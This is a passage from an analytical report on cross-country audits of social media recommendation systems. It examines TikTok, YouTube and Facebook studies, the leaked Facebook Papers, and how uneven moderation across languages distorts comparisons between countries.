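| France, summer 2025 | 130 (51%) | 102 (40%) | 24 (9%) |
| Romania, summer 2025 | 72 (35%) | 39 (19%) | 93 (46%) |
| Finland, late 2025 | 158 (56%) | 75 (27%) | 50 (18%) |

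Finnish accounts supplied 60% of these posts, so the overall figure mostly describes Finland. In France and Romania combined, the right-wing share was 44%. Centrist posts had the largest share in Romania, where the governing party and its politicians posted heavily on TikTok. Left-wing posts outnumbered right-wing ones by 59 to 31 on X in France.

There were also too few accounts to measure national differences precisely. Instagram showed one Finnish account no political posts in six sessions, then filled its seventh with extreme-right memes. When the team repeated the test before Christmas, Instagram showed the Finnish accounts 22 left-wing posts, 16 centrist ones and no right-wing ones. The repeat was not exact, because its accounts followed another left-of-centre party and liked some posts, and the team had moved a different party from the centre to the left. Even so, a comparison between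 Finland and France on Instagram would have depended on the time of year when the team ran it.

A large number of posts can disguise this problem. Posts in one account's feed tend to be alike, so they provide less information than the same number from separate accounts. A standard correction is:

effective number of posts = total posts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of posts per account, and ρ measures how alike the posts in one account are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). The 18 accounts in the summer test saw 1,337 political posts, or about 74 each. If ρ were 0.3, those posts would carry only as much information as about 58 independent ones, or 19 per country. With samples of that size, Finland's 75% would differ significantly from Romania's 35% but not from France's 51%. The real value of ρ is unknown, but abrupt changes like those in the Finnish feed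 suggest that it isn't small.

Räsänen and colleagues also found that accounts showing interest in the left still saw 182 right-wing posts and 59 left-wing ones. But right-wing posts outnumbered left-wing ones in only seven of the 12 account histories, so a few very lopsided feeds make up much of the total.

A survey of 3,063 young adults in the same countries found a more uniform pattern across countries. Among Finns strongly on the left, 44% felt that what they saw on social media matched their views very poorly, compared with 5% of those strongly on the right. The figures were 38% and 11% in France, and 37% and 10% in Romania. The respondents had long-standing feeds and were describing impressions rather than counting posts. Established feeds may be more alike across countries than the new accounts' feeds were, or people on the left may be more sensitive to opposing views.

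Any skew to the right could have several sources. Räsänen and colleagues cite a 2024 Politico analysis, which found that far-right politicians in the EU were more active on TikTok than centrists. They also cite a 2025 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that TikTok recommended Republican content more often during the 2024 US elections.

A study from July 2026 found no large suppression of posts because of their stance. The two results are compatible, because one party's supporters may publish more videos. To tell uneven supply from suppression, researchers would need to compare the reach of similar posts from each side, as well as count what arrives in test accounts.

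### Search results are not recommendations

Several well-known comparisons between countries tested search rather than feeds. A search system mainly finds what a person asked for, while a feed chooses from almost everything. Search can also use engagement signals, but bad search results don't show that the feed has drifted the same way.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, searched TikTok for 12 racist and misogynistic insults, three each in English, French, German and Hungarian. In *Recommending Hate*, Matlach, Castillo and colleagues (2025) examined the first 25 results for each. In 197 of the 300, the people on screen appeared to belong to the group that the insult targets. The counts were 47 out of 75 in English, 51 in French, 55 in German and 44 in Hungarian. Only 10 videos contained the full search phrase in their text, sound or first comments, and 62 had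 no visible connection to it.

The pattern was similar in all four languages, and the gap between German (73%) and Hungarian (59%) could be due to chance. But the test had no neutral searches for comparison. One Hungarian phrase combined a sexual insult with a word that some Roma use for themselves, and it mostly returned videos by Romani women who used that word. A search system that ignored the insult might have returned many of the same videos. Searching for the word alone would have shown whether adding the insult brought up more women.

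Jung and colleagues had a much larger sample and better controls. In January and February 2023, 12 bots in six cities entered 48 English queries about COVID-19 claims every day for ten days, sorting the results in four ways. They collected about 915,000 results. Across both countries, 31.55% of top-ten results supported misinformation, and a slightly larger share opposed it.

The study compared countries using a score from −1, when every video opposes misinformation, to +1, when every video supports it. Videos higher in the list count for more. With YouTube's default sorting, the American score was −0.26 and the South African one −0.21. Jung and colleagues call this a large effect because their statistic measures how consistently one country scored above the other, and every South African score was above every American one. But the gap was small. In a list of ten, replacing one opposing video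 in eighth place with a neutral one raises the score by 3/55, or about 0.05.

The direction of the difference also depended on how the bots searched. When they sorted by user rating, the American results were slightly worse, at 0.16 against 0.15, and there was no difference when they sorted by upload date. Across the top 40 or 50 results instead of the top ten, the American lists again contained more misinformation. Jung and colleagues think YouTube may push such videos further down in the United States rather than remove them. Since people mostly look at the first few results, South Africans might still be slightly worse off.

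Escher and colleagues tested search and recommendations separately and got different results. They started from a worry among many Kyrgyz parents that YouTube teaches their children to prefer Russian. Simulated new users in Bishkek saw about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones on the home page. The mix was similar in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian.

The tilt toward Russian appeared in search. Popular search terms for children were mostly in Russian and returned mostly Russian videos. After the team translated every term into both languages, searches on children's subjects still returned more Russian and far fewer Kyrgyz videos than searches on adult subjects. For words that look the same in both languages, such as the Cyrillic spellings of "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter", the odds of getting a Russian video were almost five times the odds of getting a Kyrgyz one. Words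 that exist only in Kyrgyz returned mainly Kyrgyz videos.

In the browsing test, simulated children began by watching ten Kyrgyz children's videos. They initially received more recommendations in Kyrgyz than in any other language, but after eight steps they were getting more videos in English, or with no words at all, than in Kyrgyz. Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting Kyrgyz ones, as did children's accounts on a device where a simulated parent had watched Kyrgyz videos first.

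Escher and colleagues conclude that children see more Russian than Kyrgyz even after showing a strong preference for Kyrgyz. Their browsing results support a different claim, that the simulated children's feeds moved toward English and wordless videos. The script may have contributed to this shift because it picked each next step at random. A real child who chose a Kyrgyz cartoon whenever one appeared might have kept more of them in the feed.

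A shortage of Kyrgyz videos doesn't fully explain the shift, since two channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours for children. But far more children's videos are available in Russian and English, and many have worldwide audiences, so supply could still influence what the system suggests.

### What a feed looks like before anyone uses it

The TikTok Global Observatory, run by the non-profit AI Forensics, has the widest coverage of these tests. Four times a day, its program opens TikTok's website through home internet connections in 197 countries and territories and saves the first videos, usually about eight. It doesn't log in, scroll or watch anything. *Mapping Platform‐Mediated Proximities With the TikTok Global Observatory* (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine weeks of this data from the winter of 2022–23.

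About 69% of the videos appeared in only one country, and 90.5% appeared in four or fewer. Only 52 reached more than 100 countries. The paper reports a final dataset of 15,963 recommendations, but that can't be right, because it also reports that those 52 videos were 0.07% of the total, which implies about 74,000 different videos.

The 69% figure probably overstates how separate the national feeds are. The program recorded only about 30 videos a day in each country, so it could easily record a video in one country and miss it in another. The figure also counts each video once, however often it appeared. The most widespread video, a make-up routine by a Kazakhstan-based performer, appeared 2,513 times but carries the same weight as a video that appeared once in Nepal.

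Romano and colleagues also gave each country an isolation score. They assigned every video a value of 1 divided by the number of countries where it appeared, then averaged the values for each country. A country where half the videos were exclusive and half appeared in ten countries would score 0.55. Bangladesh scored 0.98, Indonesia 0.91, Japan 0.88, Russia 0.86 and the United States 0.68. Neighbouring countries, such as Latvia and Lithuania, tended to share more videos.

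A country's high isolation score can have little to do with its users' tastes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TikTok removed an estimated 95% of the international videos that Russian users had been able to see, so Russia's isolation partly reflects a company decision.

National feeds can also contain different videos of the same kind. TikTok's own labels were similar for videos shown in one country and for global hits. Both groups included many dances, lip-syncs, comedy clips and lifestyle videos. These labels are too broad to show whether the feeds fail in the same way, since a "comedy" video might be a harmless sketch or mock a minority.

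The Observatory also records TikTok's logged-out page, which few people use. Most users have accounts, and their feeds depend on what they have already watched. Romano and colleagues compare the logged-out page to a showroom, which probably leaves out borderline and niche videos. The page is useful for studying what TikTok offers a newcomer in each country, but not how recommendations drift in response to that person's engagement.

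None of TikTok's official research tools lets researchers see which videos the system recommends to users in a particular place. Romano and colleagues also describe errors in the engagement figures and say that some public videos are missing from the data. One tool returns only totals, after TikTok has reviewed the researcher's program.

### Why most audits still start in the West

The Observatory's near-global coverage is exceptional, since Urman and colleagues found that most audits focus on the West. Part of the reason for that focus is practical. When Jung and colleagues planned their study, Amazon's cloud service had only one location in Africa, in Cape Town, and nearly every company that rents network addresses either charged too much or didn't cover the South African cities they needed. Google's tools for collecting YouTube data didn't support Kyrgyzstan, so Escher and colleagues had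 to build their own lists of children's videos.

An account test run in another country doesn't necessarily show what most people there see. Jung and colleagues used English in both countries to keep the comparison fair, but only about 10% of South Africans speak it as their main language at home. Searches in Zulu or Afrikaans would draw on different content, and the safeguards might be weaker.

Researchers can also carry over their choice of harm from one country to another. Escher and colleagues point out that audits outside the West are mostly large comparisons that don't start from local problems. Researchers who test 20 countries for a harm they know from the United States can find it in many of them without learning whether it is the main failure in any. The result will look like evidence that recommenders fail the same way everywhere, because the test could not detect a different failure.

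Escher and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to repeat their Kyrgyz test in other countries. In Algeria they expected YouTube to favour French, the language of the former colonial power, but it most often recommended recitations of the Quran. If the team had counted only French videos, they would have seen nothing unusual. They also didn't know what Algerian families wanted from YouTube, so they couldn't say whether the recitations were a fault or exactly what people were looking for.

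## Reading leaked company research country by country

Companies hold evidence about their recommenders that outside auditors can't collect, such as ranking experiments, user surveys and private complaints from politicians. Most of the public evidence of this kind comes from documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook in 2021. These documents are useful for comparing countries because Facebook introduced MSI, its formula for rewarding comments and reshares, almost everywhere in 2018. Parties and publishers in several countries then told Facebook staff about its effects. But the documents that journalists have described are mostly staff memos, not studies designed to compare countries.

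### How the files became public

Haugen worked on Facebook's civic integrity team for nearly two years and secretly copied the documents before leaving in May 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen points to 2018 algorithm overhaul as key problem* (2021). The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the documents that September. Haugen also filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies of the documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* reports that 17 American news organisations worked from those copies, and that a separate group of European outlets had access to the same documents.

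Readers can now check some of the originals. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists the documents that Gizmodo has published from a collection of more than 1,300, including one called "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change". In October 2023 Harvard opened FBarchive, a searchable collection of about 20,000 images and more than 800 documents. GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive* counts at least 95 countries in it. Latanya Sweeney, who leads the project, suggests that researchers examine whether Facebook's concerns were similar across those countries.

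The public knows only what employees chose to study, Haugen chose to copy, and journalists chose to report. Facebook called the leak a "curated selection" that doesn't fairly represent its work. Brian Boland, a former executive who spent more than a decade at the company, disagreed and told CBS News that the documents match his experience (*Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*).

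Selection makes it misleading to count the countries where Facebook's staff found a problem, because we don't know how many others they examined without finding one, or how many they never examined. It doesn't change individual facts, such as a Polish party's complaint to Facebook.

### What parties and publishers said about MSI

In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported what political parties had told them during a trip to the European Union. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and said the new algorithm was the reason. Hagey and Horwitz note that the documents don't identify the party.

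The Washington Post later reported more of the document, in an article that Stars and Stripes republished. Polish parties had described an online "social civil war". The two largest, the governing Law and Justice and the opposition Civic Platform, both blamed social media for deepening the country's divisions and called the situation unsustainable.

Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks but that, in the end, "you use what works". Their account describes what succeeded on Facebook after the change. Only the Polish party compared its own posts from before and after, by estimating how much they had changed.

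Mainstream parties in several other European countries also complained of an incentive to attack, and linked it to the outsize influence of radical parties. Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook, which would be a much larger effect than harsher wording. Neither newspaper names these parties or the positions, so outsiders can't check the claim against the parties' manifestos.

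The evidence from Asia is thinner. The researchers wrote that they had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, but Hagey and Horwitz give no estimates or examples from either. *Facebook grapples with Indian hate army* (Frenkel and Alba, 2021), a New York Times report, describes documents that link MSI to more misinformation in India, particularly during the pandemic, which is a different problem from parties attacking one another. India may have been one of the 11 countries where Facebook had changed the balance between MSI and video by then.

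The American complaint came from the publisher BuzzFeed. In autumn 2018 its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that Facebook's formula also rewarded junk science, disturbing news and gross images, and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content.

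Peretti and the European parties described the same incentive, in which posts that start arguments get comments and therefore wider reach. The content that benefited was only partly the same. Attacks on a rival party and a quarrel about race both involve hostility between groups, but gross images and junk science don't. The complaints therefore match across countries if the category is "provocative posts", but only in part if it is out-group hostility.

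### Checking the parties' account

The agreement among parties in different countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because parties have reasons to blame the algorithm. A party that runs a nasty campaign can say Facebook forced it to, and a party that is losing support can blame ranking for its rivals' success. Facebook had also announced the change publicly in January 2018, so parties could all name it as the cause without having detected any effect themselves.

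In the United States, senior Republicans had a different complaint about Facebook's ranking. They met Facebook executives in June 2018, and Brad Parscale, who had run digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, later said that "healthy" was a cover word for limiting the spread of conservative videos. Yet Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports a study that found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled, compared with local Democratic ones, in the first half of 2019. The study covers different pages and a different period from Parscale's claim, so it doesn't prove him wrong, but it shows that a party's complaint may be a poor guide to who gained. The researchers placed the shift toward the end of 2018 and said its cause was difficult to know.

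Some outside data exists for Poland. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed the parties' official Facebook pages for The Washington Post. He found that a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared afterwards. This supports the parties' claim about what Facebook rewarded.

The data give less support to the claim that the change made parties more negative. Civic Platform's posts had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and Law and Justice's main page became more positive after 2018. But Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the political conflict happened elsewhere. The attacks on LGBT "ideology" in Law and Justice's campaigns, for instance, did not appear on its main account.

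The most convincing Polish account may come from the far-right Confederation, which benefited from Facebook's system. In 2021 the party had 664,000 Facebook followers, more than any other Polish party, although it held only 11 seats in parliament. The head of its social media team called the system a "hate algorithm" but said it was "not the worst thing", and credited Facebook with about 70% of the party's success. His description is harder to dismiss as an excuse because he had no grievance. On the left, the social media manager of the Razem party said that quoting an opponent's stupid statement reached many people, while other posts reached only the party's supporters.

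Even so, the Confederation's popularity doesn't show how much Facebook amplified its posts. Its supporters are young and unusually active online, so the posts might do well in a chronological feed too. In one week of 2020 it had the 14 most popular posts among Polish parties, but Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever objected that rankings by reactions and comments don't show how many people saw a post. She was right about that, but Facebook did not publish the reach figures that would have settled the question.

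There were also other reasons for politics in these countries to become nastier. Poles were fighting over abortion, LGBT rights and the government's conflict with the EU. In Spain, a security firm found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before MSI and included the aftermath of a constitutional crisis, so the rise can't be attributed to ranking.

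Comparing the same parties' posts on Facebook and Twitter would help separate changes specific to Facebook from changes in politics generally. Suppose that after January 2018 the share of a party's posts that were negative rose from 50% to 80% on Facebook and from 50% to 70% on Twitter. Then 20 of the 30 points could reflect politics in general, and the other 10 would be specific to Facebook. Repeating the calculation in Poland, Spain and Taiwan would show whether the extra rise was similar in each country. The comparison works only if Twitter didn't change its ranking much in those months and the parties didn't simply copy their Facebook posts to Twitter.

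Facebook's general answer was that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions. Lever added that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, which it isn't. This is a fair reply to the strongest version of the charge, and some press coverage invited it. Polskie Radio's *Facebook fomented online 'social-civil war' in Poland* (2021) turned the parties' description into a statement that Facebook had caused the war. But the reply doesn't address the parties' narrower claim that the formula rewarded attacks. The formula could reward attacks in every country even if polarisation fell in some of them for other reasons.

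The strongest support for the narrower claim comes from Facebook's tests. Downstream MSI, one part of MSI, raised a post's rank if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this effect for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Mark Zuckerberg was willing to test a broader version but not to launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Because the tests deliberately changed the ranking, they are better evidence of cause than the parties' recollections. However, they measured false content rather than attacks, and the published accounts don't break down the results by country.

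Lars Backstrom, who oversaw News Feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Later changes went further, at least for American news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compared reactions to news with reactions to posts by restaurant chains, shops and sports leagues. The parties' complaints therefore describe a feed that Facebook has since changed, and the same parties could give different answers today.

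### Two accounts created by Facebook staff

Facebook's researchers also created accounts to see what the company would suggest to a new user. For "Carol's Journey to QAnon", a report from July 2019, a researcher posed as a conservative mother in North Carolina and engaged with whatever Facebook suggested. According to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021), the suggestions included conspiracy theories within two days. The Philadelphia Inquirer says it took five days to reach QAnon, an extremist conspiracy movement. The two figures can both be right if the first suggestions concerned other theories.

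A Bloomberg article that BusinessWorld ran as *In just 21 days, Facebook led new user to gore, fake news* gives the fullest timeline of the Indian test. Staff created an account for a fictional 21-year-old woman on 4 February 2019 and followed only pages and groups that Facebook recommended or that they found through those recommendations. Because the account had no friends, there was little to see on it, and Facebook's video tab showed what the staff called "softcore porn". On 11 February they began exploring suggestions, starting with harmless-looking pages such as BBC News India and the official page of the BJP, the governing party.

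Three days later, a suicide bombing in Kashmir killed 40 Indian security personnel. The feed soon filled with anti-Pakistan abuse, anti-Muslim posts, fake photographs of bombings and images of corpses. The researcher wrote that they had seen more images of dead people in three weeks than in their entire life. A group supposedly for jokes posted a false report that an airstrike had killed 300 terrorists.

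| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Invented user | Conservative mother in North Carolina | Woman aged 21 |
| Date of report | July 2019 | February 2019 |
| What the account did | Engaged with Facebook's suggestions | Followed suggested pages and groups, and others found through them |
| Time taken | Conspiracy theories within two days, QAnon within five | Hostile nationalist posts soon after the bombing, which came three days after the first suggestions were followed |
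| What filled the feed | Conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content | Anti-Pakistan and anti-Muslim posts, false war news and gore |
| Major outside event | None reported | Bombing in Kashmir, then Indian airstrikes |

In both tests, following Facebook's suggestions was enough to reach extreme material without searching for it. Both feeds changed within days or weeks, but the headline figures of "two days" and "21 days" make the timing look more alike than it was. The Indian feed changed after a bombing, while the American feed changed without any reported outside event. Some of the most quoted posts from the Indian feed concern airstrikes that came 12 days after the bombing. Those posts could only have appeared at the end of the test, at least 15 days after the account began following suggestions.

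The topics were local, but that doesn't show that tastes differed. A bombing changes the inventory overnight, much as the end of the festival did in market B. People who run pages post about the attack, and even a feed with no engagement ranking would contain more anger at Pakistan. *Facebook dithered in curbing divisive user content in India* (2021), an Associated Press report published by Michigan Public, notes that the Indian researchers acknowledged the three weeks were not typical. They argued that the test showed how such material could take over during a major crisis. That is a sensible reading, but a result from a crisis is hard to compare with an American test in calmer weeks.

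The kind of groups available also mattered. In December 2019 Facebook found that the median group size in India was 140,000 members. Employees who read the test report observed that administrators let people post whatever they liked, regardless of the group's stated subject. A user could join a group for jokes and receive war propaganda even if the recommender had not selected a propaganda group. Weak detection of hate speech in Hindi probably let more of it through.

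Organised campaigns can also make the content they supply look like what local people want. In another report, written after India's 2019 election, Facebook found that more than 40% of top views in Bengal were "fake/inauthentic", and that one inauthentic account had over 30 million views. A researcher who used the most-viewed posts to judge what Bengalis wanted would partly be measuring the work of whoever ran those accounts.

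The invented users also differed, as Carol was conservative from the start. *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, the Washington Post's account of the Indian test in News India Times, stresses that hateful posts arrived without any direction from the user. But the Indian test user followed the BJP's page, which gave the system a political signal even if Facebook had suggested the page. As reported, neither test had a control account or a second account with the same script.

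Journalists disagree about where the Indian user lived. Bloomberg puts her in Jaipur, which fits the Post's "North India", but Frenkel and Alba put her in Kerala, in the far south. Most people in Kerala speak Malayalam, while many of the worst posts were in Hindi. If the account represented a Keralan, the system was pushing material in another region's language, but if it represented someone in Jaipur, the posts were in the language most of her neighbours use.

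Testing a single account per country can show that something is possible, but reveals almost nothing about how often it happens. If only 5% of similar new users ended up with such a feed, one test would still find it one time in 20. If the rate were 5% in the United States and 90% in India, both tests would find such a feed 4.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.9). That is unlikely but possible, so two similar results don't rule out even a very large difference between the countries.

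These tests also mix two systems, one that suggests groups and pages and another that ranks posts from the groups and pages a user has joined. An account with no friends depends heavily on the first. Most real users also see posts from people they know, which may dilute the suggested material or add to it. A Kashmiri student told the Post that his own feed filled with hateful messages during the same crisis, so real users did see such posts. But one of those messages, a call to shoot Kashmiris, came from a fellow student and not from a suggested group.

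Facebook said the Indian test of "one hypothetical test account" had prompted more rigorous analysis and helped it improve its recommendations. It also said it had halved the amount of hate speech people saw in 2021, to 0.05% of what they viewed. That rate is for users in general, so it doesn't show how much a user in India saw.

Facebook similarly dismissed Carol's journey as a study of a hypothetical user and said it had since stopped recommending political groups. The Markup could check whether it had stopped, because it was collecting data from a panel of real American users. It found that Facebook kept recommending partisan groups, most heavily to Trump voters. Part of the reason later emerged from internal logs. Facebook judged a group by its last seven days of posts, so a political group that stopped posting for a week was removed from the blocked list, and some devices kept using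 old lists for a day or two. Facebook replied that the groups The Markup had identified made up only 0.2% of all groups recommended to the panel. India had no equivalent panel to show whether the fix worked better there.

### The whistleblower accounts of March 2026

In March 2026 the BBC published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, mainly from Meta and TikTok, alongside its documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*. OSnews' *Meta and TikTok let harmful content rise after evidence outrage drove engagement* credits the reporting to Marianna Spring and Mike Radford, and MyJoyOnline reprinted their article in full. The article makes serious claims about both companies but gives no evidence on how ranking works in different countries.

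A former Meta engineer said a senior executive had decided to stop limiting "borderline" (harmful but legal) posts because the company was losing users' attention to TikTok. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, shared internal research on Reels, Instagram's short videos. In that research, bullying and harassment were 75% more common in comments on Reels than in those on the main Instagram feed, hate speech was 19% more common, and violence and incitement were 7% more common. The figures compare two products, and the article doesn't say which countries the comments came from. Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain.

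The article's country examples concern moderation. A TikTok employee showed the BBC internal records in which a complaint about a politician being compared to a chicken had higher priority than two from teenagers. A 17-year-old in France had reported bullying and impersonation, and a 16-year-old in Iraq had reported that someone was sharing sexualised images said to be of her. The examples suggest that the same priorities disadvantaged teenagers in two very different countries, but two cases chosen by one employee can't show how TikTok treats either country in general. TikTok called the claims fabricated and said that dedicated teams handle child safety cases separately.

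Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, said that engineers working on the ranking treated each video as an ID number, paid little attention to its content and relied on safety teams to remove harmful posts. Douyin describes its own system in much the same way. Ding also saw more borderline posts appear as TikTok kept adjusting the algorithm, but he didn't say in which countries.

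The BBC quotes a sentence from an internal Facebook study that compares the company's feed to fast food. The Washington Post had already quoted the same sentence in its 2021 article about Poland, so both stories appear to rely on one document, the European trip report. Treating them as separate confirmations would count that report twice.

Motyl also described experiments that would be much more useful for comparing countries. Between 2019 and 2023, he worked on tests of different ways of ranking feeds, sometimes on hundreds of millions of people. With samples that large, Meta could almost certainly compare the effect of one ranking change in dozens of countries, but the BBC's article gives no such results.

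## Allowing for weaker safeguards in some languages

The leaked Facebook documents also record how much protection the company gave each country. Comparisons of feeds have to allow for this, because weak filtering can look like a difference in taste, as in market C. Suppose a ranking system picks 1,000 posts for English speakers and 1,000 for Amharic speakers in Ethiopia, and 100 in each set are hostile. If safeguards catch 60 of the hostile English posts and 10 of the Amharic ones, English speakers see 40 hostile posts among 940 (4%), and Amharic speakers see 90 among 990 (9%).

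Researchers can undo the difference if they know what share of hostile posts the safeguards caught:

hostile posts ranked = hostile posts seen / (1 − share caught)

This gives 40 / 0.4 = 100 for English and 90 / 0.9 = 100 for Amharic. But if the researchers estimated the English share at 50% instead of 60%, they would calculate only 80 hostile English posts and wrongly conclude that the ranking favours hostility more in Amharic.

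Even an accurate figure corrects only the latest round of ranking. Creators and the model both learn from the hostile posts that stay up, so a language with weak safeguards may end up with more hostile posts to rank.

### Spending, classifiers and tiers at Facebook

Frenkel and Alba described a document in which 87% of the time Facebook budgeted for classifying misinformation went to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. Facebook objected that the figures left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) cites a report in The Atlantic that also gives 13% for the rest of the world, which is probably the same figure.

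A 2020 summary described by News India Times gives a similar split, with 84% of the misinformation budget for "global remit/language coverage" going to the United States. Less than 10% of Facebook's daily users lived there, so the company budgeted at least 47 times as much per American user as per user elsewhere. Protection may have been less unequal than spending. A classifier for a small language can cost as much as one for a large language, and work on English also helps English speakers in India and Nigeria.

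The missing classifiers are more direct evidence. In an undated study of Hindu nationalist networks, Facebook staff wrote that much of the content went undetected because the company had no Hindi or Bengali classifiers. Facebook says it introduced hate-speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020, and added ones for violence and incitement in both languages in 2021. If staff wrote the study after 2018, the accounts conflict, unless the Hindi classifier caught too little to be useful. By Facebook's dates, Hindi had a classifier for hate speech but none for violence and incitement when the Indian test account ran in February 2019.

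An internal audit in June 2020 found that Facebook had no algorithms that could identify posts about COVID-19 in the local language in Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and that it couldn't identify links to misinformation in India and Indonesia. Where automated detection was missing, the company depended on users' complaints. But in late 2019 a group of civil society organisations told Facebook that technical problems were causing it to dismiss many valid complaints, including reports of death threats. Facebook had also not translated its rules into Urdu, Pakistan's national language, and had only flipped the English version to read from right to left.

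Facebook also ranked countries. Platformer's *The tier list* describes a meeting at the end of 2019 at which leaders decided how much protection each country would get around elections:

| Tier | Countries | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | Continuous monitoring from "war rooms", data dashboards, alerts to election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, with fewer resources for enforcing the rules and for alerts outside the election period |
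| Two | 22 countries | No war rooms |
| Three | All others | Review of election material only if moderators escalated it |

A country's tier is a poor guide to how well Facebook protected its languages. India was in the top tier while staff were complaining that Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended the unequal allocation by citing UN principles, which ask companies to consider how severe and widespread a harm is and whether they can remedy it.

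That defence is reasonable, but it creates a statistical problem. One internal note recommended building classifiers first for countries with ongoing violence and estimated that each would take about a year. If Facebook followed that advice, hate-speech classifiers would be most common where hate speech was already worst. A researcher who simply compared countries with and without classifiers might then conclude that classifiers make feeds more hateful.

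The opposite bias is possible too. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, and notes that such languages lack the data needed to train accurate models. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) also blames companies' reluctance to invest in markets that earn them little. If that is right, safeguards are weakest in poorer countries, which also differ from rich ones in news media, politics and much else that affects a feed.

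### What has changed since

Facebook has hired more moderators and language experts since those documents, but the largest recent change weakened protection in the United States. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking there and replace it with Community Notes, which users write. Elsewhere, according to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, the company may still show a post to fewer people if a fact-checker rates it false. For this one safeguard, American users now have less protection than users in France or India. Researchers comparing false posts across countries would therefore adjust their results in the wrong direction if they still assumed that the American feed was the best protected.

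Safeguards for teenagers have also changed. In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit by 29 American states and agreed to time limits for minors, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026). Feeds for minors in the United States will also not necessarily be personalised. Test accounts posing as teenagers may meet a different product in the United States than in countries without such rules.

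The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many moderators work in each EU language, which makes staffing easier to compare. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* divides those numbers by the amount of content in each language. For the same amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic have on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube but only 7.5% as many on X. A comparison between English and Arabic feeds would therefore probably need a much larger correction on X than on YouTube.

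The reports have serious gaps. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds problems in all of them. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Using that figure to calculate Dutch moderators per user would give less than half the true number.

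### Myanmar and Ethiopia

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, weak safeguards coincided with extreme violence and deliberate hate campaigns, so the contribution of ranking is especially hard to isolate.

In August 2018 a UN fact-finding mission called for Myanmar's military leaders to be prosecuted for genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Euronews (2018) reported that the mission described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for spreading hate in a country where most users knew the internet only through Facebook, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". According to Silicon Republic, the mission left the extent to which Facebook posts had led to violence for further investigation. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) summarises the mission's account of decades of ethnic tension, in which the military and others spread hate speech. Much of the hateful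 content available to recommend therefore came from organised groups, regardless of what ordinary users preferred.

Facebook commissioned its own review from the consultancy BSR and published it in late 2018. The company then admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence, according to The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022). This admission was about safeguards, and Facebook did not concede that ranking had spread the hatred.

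In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty argues that Facebook's algorithms actively amplified anti-Rohingya content and that even well-resourced moderation would probably not have been enough. Part of the evidence is a 2014 campaign in which Facebook supplied stickers for users to post in reply to hateful messages. TIME reports that an activist who took part told Amnesty the algorithm counted the stickers as engagement and showed the hateful posts to more people. If the activist was right, ranking spread hateful posts further because users replied to oppose them, which neither local taste nor a lack of moderators would explain. But this is one participant's account, and it gives no figures for reach.

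Amnesty also cites a video of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had banned in 2018. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests another video to someone who has just watched one, according to Fortune (2022). Without a comparison, this figure doesn't show that chaining amplified the video more than others, since it might supply the same share of views for cooking videos. The case also involves a failed safeguard, because enforcing the ban would have stopped the video however Facebook ranked it.

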